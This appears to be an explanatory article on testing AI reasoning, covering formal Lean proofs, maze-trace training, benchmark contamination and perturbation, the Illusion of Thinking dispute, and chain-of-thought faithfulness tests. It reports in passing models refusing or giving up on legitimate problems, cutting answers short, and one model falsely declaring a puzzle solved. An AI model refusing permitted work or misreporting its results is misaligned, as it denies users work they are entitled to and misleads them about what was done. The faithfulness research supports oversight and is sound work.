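The problem is to find how large *k* = *a* + *b* − *n* can be if *a*! × *b*! divides *n*! × *k*! exactly, where *n*! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to *n*. For *a* = 5, *b* = 3 and *n* = 6, *k* is 2, and 5! × 3! = 720 divides 6! × 2! = 1,440. For *a* = 6, *b* = 4 and *n* = 8, *k* is again 2, but 6! × 4! = 17,280 does not divide 8! × 2! = 80,640.

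The theorem says that for any constants 0 < *C*₁ < *C*₂ and 0 < ε < 1/2, infinitely many triples (*a*, *b*, *n*) meet the condition with

*C*₁ log *n* < *k* < *C*₂ log *n*,

and with *a* and *b* both between ε*n* and (1 − ε)*n*.

The proof sets *n* = 2*m*, *b* = *m* and *a* = *m* + *k*. The condition then becomes that the binomial coefficient C(*m* + *k*, *k*) divides C(2*m*, *m*). In the two examples, 10 divides 20, but 15 does not divide 70. One number divides another if no prime appears more often in its factorization than in the other's, so the proof can deal with each prime *p* separately. By Kummer's theorem, the number of times *p* divides C(2*m*, *m*) equals the number of carries when adding *m* to itself in base *p*. For example, 3 is 11 in binary. Adding 11 to itself takes two carries, and C(6, 3) = 20 contains the factor 2 twice.

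It is therefore enough to find an *m* that produces, for every prime *p*, at least as many carries as the number of times *p* divides any one of the numbers from *m* + 1 to *m* + *k*. Primes above 2*k* always meet this requirement. For the smaller primes, the proof counts the values of *m* between *M* and 2*M* that might fail, either because they produce too few carries or because they lie just below a multiple of an unusually high power of *p*. When *M* is large, each of these two groups contains less than a third of the candidates, so at least one *m* works for all the primes at once.

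Since the kernel accepts the proof, the formal theorem follows from Lean's axioms, and nobody has to trust an AI system's claim that it does. Someone still has to check that the proof is complete. *Using Aristotle API for AI-Assisted Theorem Proving in Lean 4* (2026) explains that Lean has a placeholder called "sorry" that lets it accept a statement whose proof is unfinished.

Even with a verified proof, the theorem may not answer Erdős's question. Taken literally, the question has an uninteresting answer. If *b* = *n*, then *k* = *a*, and *a*! × *n*! always divides *n*! × *a*!, so *k* can be as large as one likes. Lean would accept a proof of that too. The upper limit of (1 − ε)*n* excludes this case, but the kernel can't check whether the limit captures what Erdős meant. The mathematician Terence Tao also observed that the theorem is not the best possible, because the argument works for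 *k* up to exp(*c*√(log *n*)) for some small constant *c*, which eventually far exceeds any multiple of log *n*. A reader who takes "how large" to mean the largest possible *k* could accept the proof and still consider the question open.

Formal statements can also contain plain mistakes. In a Lean community (2026) discussion of a claimed result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, one participant looked up the formal statement it relied on and thought it was wrong. AI systems now write many of these statements. *On Some Problems from the Kourovka Notebook* (2026) reports that Aristotle solved eight problems from a well-known collection and also drafted the formal versions. Most of the drafts needed little editing, but someone still had to read them all to find the ones that needed more. On a public Lean leaderboard for AI systems, each new problem is likewise reviewed,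 while the solutions are checked automatically.

The Lean file for problem 728 is poor evidence of how the two systems found the proof. The proof's strategy resembles earlier work by Erdős and by Carl Pomerance, and the kernel would accept the same file whether the systems invented the strategy or adapted it from their training text. A Lean file also doesn't record the help a system received. For example, the people working on the Kourovka problems found that Aristotle tended to give up on problems it recognised as open, so they sometimes rephrased a problem or split off its hardest part.

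A formal proof may differ from the argument it was supposed to confirm. For *Optimal bounds for an Erdős problem on matching integers to distinct multiples* (2026), ChatGPT drafted a proof and Aristotle wrote a Lean version, which passed Lean's check. The mathematicians noticed a gap in the draft only afterwards. It used a function that had to give a different output for every input but didn't. They translated the Lean proof back into ordinary language and found that Aristotle had replaced the function with one that worked.

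The much larger Navier–Stokes proof that OpenAI published in September 2026 was also formalised in Lean only after it was found. In the company's account, which the programmer Simon Willison quotes, its agents took about 88 hours to find the result, and GPT-6 Astra took another 17 to formalise and verify it. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* notes that anyone can check the Lean version by machine. OpenAI also said that the result establishes statements C and D of the official problem, so outsiders know which text to compare with the formal theorem.

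### Training on traces from other problems

If written reasoning is useful because its steps are valid, a model trained on irrelevant steps should do badly. Valmeekam and colleagues tested this with mazes on a 30-by-30 grid. They trained models of about 380 million parameters from scratch on 500,000 examples, each with a maze, a trace of the search for a path, and the path.

The traces came from A*, a standard search algorithm. A* gives each square it discovers a score *f* = *g* + *h*, where *g* is the number of moves from the start and *h* is what the distance to the goal would be without walls. If the start is (1, 3) and the goal is (2, 5), the square (1, 4) has *g* = 1 and *h* = 2, for a score of 3, while (1, 2) has *g* = 1 and *h* = 4, for a score of 5. A* puts discovered squares on an open list, then repeatedly takes the square with the lowest score, marks it as closed and adds its free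 neighbours to the list, until it closes the goal. The researchers' verifier replays a model's trace and rejects it if, for example, it enters a wall, closes a square that is not on the open list, or leads to a different path from the one the model gives.

Other models were trained on the same mazes and paths, but with the traces randomly swapped between mazes. The table gives results for new mazes of the type each model was trained on, either mazes without loops or mazes with randomly placed walls.

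| Training examples | Loop-free mazes: correct paths | Valid traces among these | Random-wall mazes: correct paths | Valid traces among these |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path only | 10.0% | no traces | not reported | no traces |
| Correct traces | 79.9% | 97.7% | 56.2% | 81.1% |
| Swapped traces | 83.3% | 0% | 89.1% | 0% |

The model trained on swapped traces still outperformed the one trained on correct traces on random-wall mazes when the researchers repeated the training from different initial weights (86.8% against 64.9%). They also trained the models further, rewarding only correct paths. On random-wall mazes, this raised the accuracy of the model trained on correct traces from 56.2% to 89.1%, but the share of its correct solutions that had valid traces fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. On loop-free mazes, that share stayed at about 98%.

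These results show that a model can benefit from writing a trace unrelated to its problem, but not that a model trained on correct traces ignores them. Swapped traces contain no useful information about the maze, so training on them teaches a model to find the path by other means. A model trained on correct traces may come to depend on the traces it writes and fail after making a mistake in one. The errors are consistent with this explanation but don't prove it. For the model trained on correct traces of loop-free mazes, about 36% of traces across all the test mazes contained text that the verifier could not parse.

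The advantage of swapped traces also disappeared in a larger model. Valmeekam and colleagues fine-tuned the language model Qwen3-8B on 50,000 loop-free mazes and tested it on another type with long corridors. It solved 78.2% after training on paths alone, 76.6% with swapped traces and 99.3% with correct ones. On cave-like mazes, it solved 61.5% after training on paths alone, 53.4% with correct traces and 38.1% with swapped ones. The fair comparison for swapped traces is with training on paths alone, and they did worse in both tests. Valmeekam and colleagues nevertheless regard the findings as largely consistent with the earlier ones, because the model solved hardly any of the loop-free mazes before fine-tuning.

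Puduppully and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the maze study, found the same with iGSM. On problems within the training range of difficulty, the model trained on swapped traces got 82% of answers right, while a model trained without traces got 88%. On problems with 15 operations, accuracy was 99% with correct traces, 20% with swapped traces and 25% with none. The content of the steps therefore mattered a great deal on harder problems, but the steps didn't have to be valid. When the researchers scrambled about the first fifth of the text in each training solution, accuracy hardly changed, although none of the model's solutions passed the checker.

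A valid solution can make a model seem to plan more than it does. The model trained on correct iGSM solutions almost never computed a quantity it didn't need. The paper that introduced iGSM interpreted this as a sign of planning, but the training solutions never included unnecessary quantities either. When another model was trained on solutions that computed every quantity, only 40% of its solutions to 15-operation problems had no unnecessary ones. The researchers also changed the question in some problems and kept the rest of the text. The first model then included unnecessary quantities in 3.7% of its correct solutions to 20-operation problems, up from 0.4%, and most of these quantities were steps towards answering the original question.

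### Whether to call it thinking

In a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, Kambhampati and colleagues argue that researchers should stop calling the text a model writes before its answer "reasoning" or "thinking". They say a model may write "aha" or "wait" because people do, without anything corresponding to a sudden insight. They also object to treating the length of the text as a measure of effort. In one experiment, a model trained on complicated mazes often wrote extremely long traces for grids with no walls, and it solved only 5 of 100 such grids.

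They accept that the text improves performance, and suggest that it works as a learned addition to the prompt. For a task *T*, there may be some added text *PA* that makes the model more likely to succeed:

P(model solves *T* given *T* + *PA*) > P(model solves *T* given *T* alone).

This formula does not require *PA* to be understandable to people. Kambhampati and colleagues concede that the text may sometimes be interpretable, but they don't think users can rely on it and recommend checking the solution itself. They exempt tool calls, which must have a meaning outside the model.

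Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI takes the opposite view and told Quanta Magazine that the company's model reasons "like a human would". Its mathematical results are not enough to show this. A better objection is that the maze and iGSM models are tiny, and the researchers Quanta interviewed accepted that findings from small models may not apply to the latest ones. *Chemical Chain-of-Thought Functions as a Hallucination-Prone Molecular Scratchpad* (2026) provides some evidence from models that do more realistic work. It found that chemistry models performed about equally well whether or not their text contained fabricated claims about a molecule.

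The strongest reply gives up the idea that the text is a transcript but keeps the idea that its content matters. *State over Tokens* (2025) uses the sequence 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, in which the next number is 42. One can compute it from the earlier numbers as

1×14 + 1×5 + 2×2 + 5×1 + 14×1 = 42.

The written numbers are essential to this calculation, but they don't show the multiplications and additions. A different procedure might compute two numbers at a time and write down only one. A model's text could likewise store results that the model needs later without explaining how it got them. This fits the iGSM results on harder problems, where irrelevant steps could not replace correct ones.

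Changing the 14 to 15 would help distinguish the two accounts. If the model uses the written numbers in this formula, it should answer 44. If the text only helps the model recall a familiar sequence, there is no reason to expect 44, and the model may well still answer 42.

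## Testing whether a solution method carries over to new cases

A verifier can confirm that a solution is correct but not whether the model worked it out, remembered it, or used a shortcut that works only on familiar questions. To tell these apart, researchers give the model new problems that the same method would solve.

### Contamination

Benchmark questions often end up on the web, where developers collect text to train models. Nwadike and colleagues distinguish two forms of the resulting contamination. In test-set contamination, the training data include the test questions or near copies of them. In task contamination, the training data include the practice examples that come with the benchmark, so the test questions are new to the model but of a familiar type.

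*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) reports a possible sign of contamination in AIME scores. Human contestants did better on the 2025 competition than on the 2024 one, but the models did worse. Developers were less likely to have trained the models on the 2025 questions, which were newer. The researchers could not rule out that the 2025 questions were harder for the models.

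Fresh questions remove the first problem but not the second, because a model may already have practised the same kind of task, such as school maths. Dealing with task contamination requires changing something that practice would not have covered, like the rules or the size of the problem.

### Changing one thing at a time

Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, describe a problem in which Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday, and on Sunday double the number he picked on Friday. The answer is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190. A researcher could vary it in these ways:

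| Change | Example | Correct answer | Another possible reason for a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names | Mei picks plums | 190 | Chance variation between runs |
| Numbers | 31 on Friday and 46 on Saturday | 139 | Harder arithmetic |
| Irrelevant fact | Five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average | 190 | The model takes the fact as a hint that small kiwis don't count |
| Rules | "Double" now means "three times" | 234 | The model overlooks the new definition |
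| Size | On Monday, Oliver picks as many as on Friday and Saturday together | 292 | A slip in a longer calculation |

Each type of failure has more than one possible cause, so researchers need to test many versions of each problem, along with the originals, under the same conditions. It also helps to include problems with no answer, as the *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (2026) does. If the question no longer says how many kiwis Oliver picked on Friday, a model that still answers 190 has probably memorized the original. *Reasoning, Code, or Both?* (2026) recommends generating unpublished variants, since models may also have trained on the public ones.

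Tests that change the rules are called counterfactual tasks. In base 9, for example, 36 + 58 is 105, because 6 + 8 is one nine and five ones. A model that has learned how to carry could adapt the method to the new base, while one that relies on familiar sums may give the base-10 answer, 94. In 2024, Wu, Qiu and colleagues used such tasks to test whether language models were "reasoning or reciting", a phrase from their paper's title.

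### Two measures of stability

Højer, who prefers to call what models do "inference", proposes two measures of how closely a model's predictions follow logic. The first compares the model's probabilities before and after a change that preserves the logic of the input. If *T* is a set of such changes, the model is stable to within ε_T when

TV(κ_θ(· | *x*), κ_θ(· | *t*(*x*))) ≤ ε_T for every *t* in *T*.

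TV is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. Suppose a model must answer the kiwi problem immediately, and assigns a probability of 0.90 to 190, 0.06 to 185, and 0.04 to all other answers combined. Adding the sentence about small kiwis changes these probabilities to 0.55, 0.41 and 0.04. The distance is (0.35 + 0.35 + 0) / 2 = 0.35, so ε_T for this model is at least 0.35.

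The second measure is the probability the model gives to conclusions that a rule of logic licenses. For a rule *r*, it requires

κ_θ(*y* | *x*) ≥ 1 − δ_r for every *x* from which *r* licenses the conclusion *y*.

A model tested on the rule that "if A then B" and "A" together imply "B" might give the right conclusion a probability of 0.97 in a sentence about rain and wet streets, but only 0.70 in one with invented words. The condition covers every case, so δ_r depends on the worst one and is at least 0.30.

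The measures work best together, because a model that answered 7 to everything would have a perfect ε_T of 0 but a poor δ_r. Both are hard to apply to a model that writes a chain of thought, because the next token is then the first word of the chain, and a harmless change in how the chain begins would count as instability. Comparing the final answers over many runs avoids this. ε_T doesn't suit changes to the numbers, which should change the answer. Højer has not yet tested the measures on models, and thinks good scores would show only that a model's predictions are stable.

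### From GSM-Symbolic to current models

Mirzadeh and colleagues turned 100 questions from GSM8K, a popular set of school maths problems, into templates whose names and numbers could be changed. They generated 50 versions of each question and tested 25 models on the 50 sets of 100 questions. A model's accuracy could differ a lot between sets. Gemma2-9B, a small open model from Google, scored more than 12 percentage points higher on its best set than on its worst. For 21 of the 25 models, accuracy on the original questions was towards the top of the range, which could be a sign of contamination. Changing the numbers reduced accuracy more than changing the names.

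Accuracy fell further when the researchers added conditions. In one problem, a phone call costs $0.60 a minute for the first 10 minutes and $0.50 a minute after that, so a 60-minute call costs $31. A harder version lowers the price to $0.30 a minute after 25 minutes, so the call costs $24. The hardest version also takes 25% off bills above $10, so the call costs $18.

Adding irrelevant facts to the problems reduced accuracy the most. When one problem included the detail that five of Sunday's kiwis were smaller than average, OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama3-8B both subtracted 5 and answered 185. On such questions, the accuracy of the small model Phi-3-mini fell by more than 65%, and even o1-preview, an early reasoning model, did significantly worse. Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that the models were matching patterns from their training data instead of reasoning formally.

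The evidence from changing names and numbers in questions is weaker than it first seemed. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, repeated this part of the study with 20 of the open models. Their analysis gives each template its own level of difficulty, because 50 versions of one question are not independent of each other. They found a statistically significant change for only 8 of the 20 models. The new versions also tended to contain larger numbers than the originals, and adjusting for this made the change non-significant for four of the eight. For one model, Phi-2, the drop disappeared when the model wrote a program and an interpreter did the arithmetic, which suggests that the model had trouble with the arithmetic rather than with choosing the steps.

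A drop that isn't statistically significant may still be real, particularly with only 100 original questions to compare against. Długosz and colleagues didn't retest the added conditions or irrelevant facts, so they don't explain the largest drops.

Those drops seem to be much less common in stronger models. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) used the same 100 questions and found that distracting information caused a collapse only in GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. The stronger models also handled most changes in wording and format.

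*Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) altered the text of AIME problems in 13 ways to make them harder to read, for example by spelling each word backwards, interleaving two problems word by word, or defining "most" to mean "least". The prompt explained how to undo the change. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro mostly handled these changes, while open-weight models lost up to 54% of their accuracy on average. Claude Opus 4.6 refused many of the prompts, but those refusals are weak evidence of whether it could have solved the problems.

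A model that could solve the original problem can still fail this test by misreading the disguised text. To isolate one possible cause of failure, Golikov and colleagues asked models to solve several ordinary problems in a row. The open models did worse on the last problem than on the same problem alone, so a long stretch of earlier work was enough to cause errors. The disguises also leave the answer unchanged, so a model that had memorised an AIME answer could pass by recognising the question. Good results are therefore stronger evidence that a model can handle odd formats than that it has a general method.

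Newer models can also lose accuracy when a problem is changed. The *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* gives examples of frontier models doing so on altered competition problems. These examples are meant to illustrate what the challenge's problem variants can expose, and they don't establish how often accuracy drops.

### The dispute over *The Illusion of Thinking*

In June 2025, Shojaee and colleagues, a team at Apple, published a test that varied the size of problems. They used four puzzles with simple rules:

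- In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of *n* disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves.
- In Checker Jumping, *n* red and *n* blue checkers swap sides along a line, which takes (*n* + 1)² − 1 moves.
- In River Crossing, *n* actors and their *n* agents cross in a small boat. No actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is present.
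- In Blocks World, the player rearranges stacks of blocks into a given pattern.

The team tested each model about 25 times at each puzzle size, and a simulator checked every move. They compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without extended reasoning, and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 with the ordinary model DeepSeek-V3. On the smallest puzzles, the versions without extended reasoning did as well as the reasoning versions or better. The reasoning versions did better on medium-sized puzzles, but on large ones both kinds of model fell to zero accuracy. The accuracy of OpenAI's o3-mini, another reasoning model, also collapsed.

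Accuracy on the Tower of Hanoi began to collapse at seven or eight disks. Claude almost always solved the puzzle with five disks, which takes 31 moves, yet it failed River Crossing with three pairs, which takes only 11. As puzzles approached the size at which they failed, the reasoning models began to write less, although most were far below their limit of 64,000 tokens. Giving them an algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi didn't help. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models had not developed general problem-solving abilities for planning.

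Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply written largely by Claude Opus, blamed the design of the experiments. One objection was that solutions for 13 or more disks exceed the output limit. At about 10 tokens per move, the solution takes about 41,000 tokens for 12 disks and about 82,000 for 13. Lawsen acknowledged that the models failed well before that point, but suggested that they were choosing to cut their answers short. In someone else's replication, a model had written that it would stop "to avoid making this too long".

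The Apple team then excluded the puzzles with more than 12 disks and pointed to where the errors occurred. The first wrong move typically came within about 100 moves with 10 disks, and after about 40 or 50 with eight. An illegal move at that point can't be explained by the model running out of space or stopping on its own.

Lawsen also noticed that River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs have no solution when the boat holds three, so the study had marked models down for failing to solve impossible puzzles. The team removed these cases as well, but noted that the models had already failed with three pairs.

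Lawsen also asked several models for a program that would print the solution for 15 disks, instead of the 32,767 moves themselves. The models did this with very high accuracy in fewer than 5,000 tokens, although Lawsen could afford only a few trials. The Apple team replied that such programs are well known and probably in the training data, which is a good reason to doubt that the models worked out the program themselves. But a remembered program is still a general method, since it works for any number of disks, so the result counts against the claim that the models had no method for this puzzle.

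*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025) repeated two of the puzzles with Gemini 2.5 Pro. To keep each answer short, the researchers asked for only a few Tower of Hanoi moves at a time and gave the model the current position before each request. The model still began to fail at around eight disks, so the length of a single answer can't fully explain the failures. Two copies of the model working together did worse. They often made only legal moves but went back and forth without finishing.

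In River Crossing, Gemini could solve puzzles with up to 100 pairs when the boat held four people, but it had the most trouble with four or five pairs and a boat for three. With four seats, two pairs can cross and one pair can bring the boat back. Repeating this takes 100 pairs across in 197 trips. The number of pairs is therefore a poor guide to difficulty, and changing the boat's capacity changes the method. A fair test of the effect of size has to use puzzles that keep the same method as they grow, such as the Tower of Hanoi.

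The models in these studies are now old. In 2026, Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told Quanta Magazine that Apple's results were "wrong" and came from a quirk in how developers had trained those models. Bubeck said that models from GPT-5.5 onwards don't have the problem, but the article includes no test results. Subbarao Kambhampati, who argues against calling the models' text "reasoning", thinks that Apple had found the limit on how many steps the models could follow, and that newer models can follow more steps without necessarily having learned the algorithm.

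### No method, or unreliable execution

A model can fail a long puzzle because it has no method or because it makes mistakes in carrying one out. Even a very low error rate can ruin a long answer. The Tower of Hanoi with 10 disks takes 2¹⁰ − 1 = 1,023 moves. If a model gets each move wrong 0.1% of the time, independently of the others, and never corrects itself, the chance of a perfect list is

0.999¹⁰²³ ≈ 0.36.

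With eight disks the chance would be 77%, and with 12 it would be under 2%.

The same arithmetic can explain part of what Apple found. DeepSeek-R1 solved 18.2% of the eight-disk puzzles, which take 255 moves, and its accuracy collapsed at nine disks. An error rate of about 0.67% per move would produce the eight-disk result. At the same rate, the model would solve only about 3% of nine-disk puzzles, or fewer than one in 25. Each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves, so accuracy can collapse without a sudden loss of ability.

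Accumulated errors do not explain the failures on River Crossing. A model with a 0.67% error rate per move would get through 11 moves about 93% of the time, but the models usually failed by the fourth move. A missing or faulty method is a more likely explanation. Apple's other test of execution, which gave models an algorithm for Checker Jumping, is hard to interpret. The algorithm was to try every possible move and backtrack from dead ends, so the model still had to do the search.

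Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, designed a task that needs no planning. The model gets a list of words with a number for each, and then has to keep a running total as the researchers name one word after another. If a model gets each step right with probability *p*, the number of steps it can complete with an overall success rate of *s* is about

*H* = ln(*s*) / ln(*p*).

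If a model completes each step correctly with probability *p* = 0.999, it has an even chance of completing about 693 steps without an error. At *p* = 0.9999, that rises to about 6,931 steps, so a tiny gain in accuracy per step can greatly increase the length of task a model can finish.

In practice, the error rate did not stay constant. Qwen3-32B, answering without written reasoning, was almost perfect on the first step, but its chance of getting all of the first 15 steps right was below 50%. Models made more mistakes when the researchers inserted wrong totals earlier in the conversation, but Qwen3 models that reasoned before each answer did not. In a separate test, Sinha and colleagues measured how many steps a model could complete in a single answer with at least 80% accuracy. GPT-5 completed 2,176, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. All the models were given the plan in the prompt,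 so failing this task is not evidence that a model can't plan.

One error can lead to many more. In an example from *BeyondBench* (2025), a model with 4 billion parameters made correct moves in a seven-disk Tower of Hanoi puzzle until move 23, when it put disk 5 on top of the smaller disk 3. It then wrote about 40 more invalid moves and ended at move 63 with a statement that the puzzle was complete. The shortest solution for seven disks takes 127 moves, and 63 is the number for six disks.

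If execution is the problem, checking each move should fix it. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, did this for 20 disks, which take 1,048,575 moves. They used GPT-4.1-mini, a small model without extended reasoning. Each call to the model contained the strategy, the current position and the previous move, and asked for only the next move and the position after it. The system discarded answers that were too long or badly formatted, and accepted a move once it was three votes ahead of any alternative. If each vote is right with probability *p* and there is only one wrong alternative, a lead of *k* votes selects the right move with probability

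*p*ᵏ / (*p*ᵏ + (1 − *p*)ᵏ).

For *p* = 0.999 and *k* = 3, the chance of accepting a wrong move is about one in a billion. The system completed the puzzle without an error.

This is good evidence that the model could carry out each step of a method it had been given, but it doesn't show that the model could invent the method. The surrounding software kept track of the position and passed it from one call to the next. The approach also relied on errors being mostly independent, since voting can't correct a mistake the model makes every time. *LEAD* (2026) returned to the Tower of Hanoi and Checker Jumping and also found that models needed long tasks broken up to stay reliable.

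Execution errors still matter to anyone who depends on the answer. Tal Linzen, a researcher at New York University and Google, told Quanta that an AI system should be able to "apply an algorithm reliably", whether or not people call that reasoning. Newer models still have trouble with long tasks, although these tasks involve much more than repeating a known step. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (2026) gave models 77 long jobs on a computer's command line. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 32 of them, and GPT-6 Astra did better. Several weaker models made substantial progress on jobs they didn't finish, which a score based only on completed jobs would not show.

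### Different methods with the same answers

Success on many new cases is evidence that a model has a general method, provided no shortcut works for all of them. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute and her colleagues found that reasoning models could do well on a set of visual puzzles by using what Quanta calls "surface-level 'shortcuts'". Testing the models on a thousand more puzzles that the same shortcuts could solve would not have revealed this.

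Even when a model takes no shortcut, its answers may not show which method it used. The usual program for the Tower of Hanoi moves all but the largest disk out of the way, moves the largest disk, and then moves the others on top of it, using the same procedure for each smaller stack. Another method alternates between moving the smallest disk, always in the same direction around the pegs, and making the only legal move with another disk. If the direction is chosen correctly, both methods produce the same list of moves for any number of disks.

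One can also find the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462 in several ways. One can use Euclid's algorithm, keep subtracting the smaller number from the larger until the two are equal, or factorise them as 3 × 3 × 7 × 17 and 2 × 3 × 7 × 11 and multiply the shared factors. All three methods give 21 and work for any other pair of positive whole numbers.

A well-chosen set of problems can still narrow down which method a model is using, because some pairs are harder to solve with one method than with another. For 1,000,000 and 1, Euclid's algorithm needs one division, but repeated subtraction needs 999,999 steps. If a model did much worse on pairs like this than on other pairs of similar size, that would be some evidence that it was using repeated subtraction.

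## Testing whether the answer depends on the stated reasoning

A model's answers may not show which method it used, but its chain of thought often describes one. Researchers test whether that text helped produce the answer by changing the text and checking whether the answer changes in the way the new content implies. This relationship is called causal dependence, and it is one part of faithfulness.

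### How to run the test

Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, use a question about an invented people, the Huhulians. Of all Huhulians, 30% own at least one TV, and 24% of those owners have at least four. The model has to say what percentage of Huhulians own at least four. It writes that 24% of 30% is 7.2% and picks that option. A test of this text would go as follows:

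1. Save the text, the answer and the settings that produced them.
2. Choose a step that the answer should depend on, such as the 24%.
3. Edit the step and write down the answer that should now follow. If 24% becomes 20%, that answer is 6%.
4. Ask for an answer at once, or let the model continue writing from the edited step.
5. Repeat the procedure with a matched control, an edit of about the same size that should not matter, such as a new name for the Huhulians.

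If the error changes the answer in 60% of runs and the new name changes it in 10%, the content of the step accounts for at most 50 percentage points. Researchers use several kinds of edit:

| Edit | In the example | What a model that uses the text should do |
|---|---|---|
| Cut the text short | Stop before the multiplication | Often answer differently |
| Insert an error | Change 24% to 20% | Answer 6% |
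| Paraphrase | Reword the sentences but keep their meaning | Still answer 7.2% |
| Delete a step | Remove the sentence with the 24% | Answer differently, unless it can get the figure elsewhere |
| Resample a step | Have the model write the sentence again many times | Answer differently after versions that differ in meaning |

The paraphrase tests whether the model's choice of words carries information that readers can't see. If it does, rewording the text would destroy that information and make the answers worse.

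The intervention faithfulness rate (IFR) summarises such tests. For *N* solutions, where solution *j* received *E*ⱼ edits and *e*ⱼ of them had the expected effect,

IFR = (1/*N*) Σⱼ (*e*ⱼ / *E*ⱼ).

If 3 of 4 edits to one solution and 1 of 4 edits to another have the expected effect, the IFR is (0.75 + 0.25) / 2 = 0.5. Each solution counts equally, however many edits it received. If 3 of 12 edits to the second solution had the expected effect, the IFR would still be 0.5, although only 6 of the 16 edits overall had that effect. A model that uses every step in half of its solutions and none in the rest also gets the same IFR as one that uses half the steps in every solution.

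### The 2023 experiments

Lanham and colleagues, nearly all of them at Anthropic, tested an assistant model with 175 billion parameters on eight sets of multiple-choice questions. Its stated reasoning averaged about four sentences. They cut the reasoning off after each sentence, had another model insert a mistake into one sentence, and had the opening paraphrased.

The results varied greatly by task. On AQuA, a set of algebra problems, the reasoning text changed the answer more than 60% of the time. On three sets of school science questions, it did so less than 10% of the time. Inserting mistakes into the text ranked the tasks in almost the same order, and paraphrasing it made little difference to accuracy. The results probably varied because the model didn't need the text for the science questions. It got 96% of the easiest set right without writing anything, compared with 28% on AQuA. Smaller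 models also relied on the text more. On seven of the eight tasks, a 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer after reasoning more often than the large one did.

Written reasoning can affect a model's answers without making them much more accurate. On LogiQA, a set of logic questions, writing out the reasoning raised accuracy by only one point, but AQuA was the only task where the answers depended more on the written reasoning.

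These experiments counted any change of answer, but a change alone is weak evidence that the model used the content of the stated reasoning. In the TV example, the inserted mistake led the model to calculate 6%, which wasn't one of the options. The model chose 4.67%, although 7.2% is slightly closer. It might have made the same choice if the edit had merely confused it.

### Predicting the new answer

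A drop in accuracy after the stated reasoning is edited is weak evidence that the answer depends on that reasoning, since nearly any damage to a text can lower accuracy. A test is harder to pass by accident if the edit should lead to a specific new answer. A confused model that picks at random among four other options will give the predicted answer a quarter of the time, and one that has to produce a number itself will almost never give it. With only two possible answers, the prediction adds nothing, because any change of answer is the predicted change.

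*Breaking the Chain* (Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues, 2026) uses tasks in which a fixed rule turns a written record into a decision. In one, the model grades a chemistry answer by marking each rubric item true or false and adding up the points. Changing a two-point item from true to false should lower the grade by exactly two points. The other tasks are checking facts with yes-or-no questions, checking claims against a table, and tracing the variables in a short program.

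They first measured how often a model's decision *y* matched its own record *m*, by the rule *C*. They then edited the record to *m*\*, asked for a new decision *y*\*, and counted the cases that passed both times:

*C*(*m*) = *y* and *C*(*m*\*) = *y*\*.

On three of the four tasks, the share of cases in which the 12 models passed both checks was roughly 20 percentage points lower than the share in which their answers matched their stated reasoning. Qwen3-235B, the biggest model in the study, had the largest gap, on tracing programs. Its answer matched its own trace in 74% of cases, but it passed both checks in only 16%. The program and its input were still in the prompt, so a model that was good at reading code could ignore the trace and work out the output again.

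On most tasks, models followed an edit more often when it introduced an error into a correct record than when it corrected a wrong one. Correcting a model's notes may therefore fail to change its answer. For example, if a teacher corrects a rubric entry, the grade may stay the same.

When the models could pass the record to a tool that applied the rule, most of the problem disappeared. The models may have been following the record but adding up the points wrongly, or the tool may have prevented them from substituting their own solution. Stronger instructions to follow the record helped only a little. Somov and colleagues also switched off the Qwen models' reasoning mode, so their results concern short, structured records and may not hold for the long chains that reasoning models write.

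### One set of problems, two kinds of edit

*Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* (Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane, September 2026) compares editing a model's stated reasoning with altering the activations behind it. The problems are chains of two to six lookups among invented names. For example, a prompt might contain the facts that Dask's teacher is Grunkum and Grunkum's neighbour is Polv, followed by the question "Who is the neighbour of Dask's teacher?" The model has to write the result of each lookup before its answer. If the answer depends on those written results, a first step with Tarn instead of Grunkum should lead to Tarn's neighbour, who is also in the prompt.

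For the text edit, the researchers replaced the name in the model's reasoning, deleted everything after it and let the model continue. For the other test, they used activation patching. They left Grunkum in the text but replaced the network's activations at that position with those from a run in which the model had written Tarn. In both tests, they counted a result as a success only if the model gave the predicted answer.

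| | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-1.7B |
|---|---|---|
| Usable runs, out of 250 | 224 | 120 |
| Text edit gives the predicted answer | 88.2% | 67.6% |
| Activation patch gives the predicted answer | 76.9% | 54.8% |
| Activation patch, two lookups | 75–79% at every length | 68.4% |
| Activation patch, six lookups | 75–79% at every length | 29.7% |

The controls support the view that the models used these steps. In the larger model, patching a random position produced the predicted answer only about 11% of the time, and patching after the model had answered never produced it. When Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane compared the two tests case by case, the text edit alone succeeded in 111 cases and the patch alone in 14. The difference between the tests was greatest on the easiest problems, which required two lookups, where it was 20.2 percentage points, compared with 6.6 on problems requiring six. They conclude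 that text editing overstates how much the answer depends on the stated reasoning, and that its scores are best treated as upper bounds.

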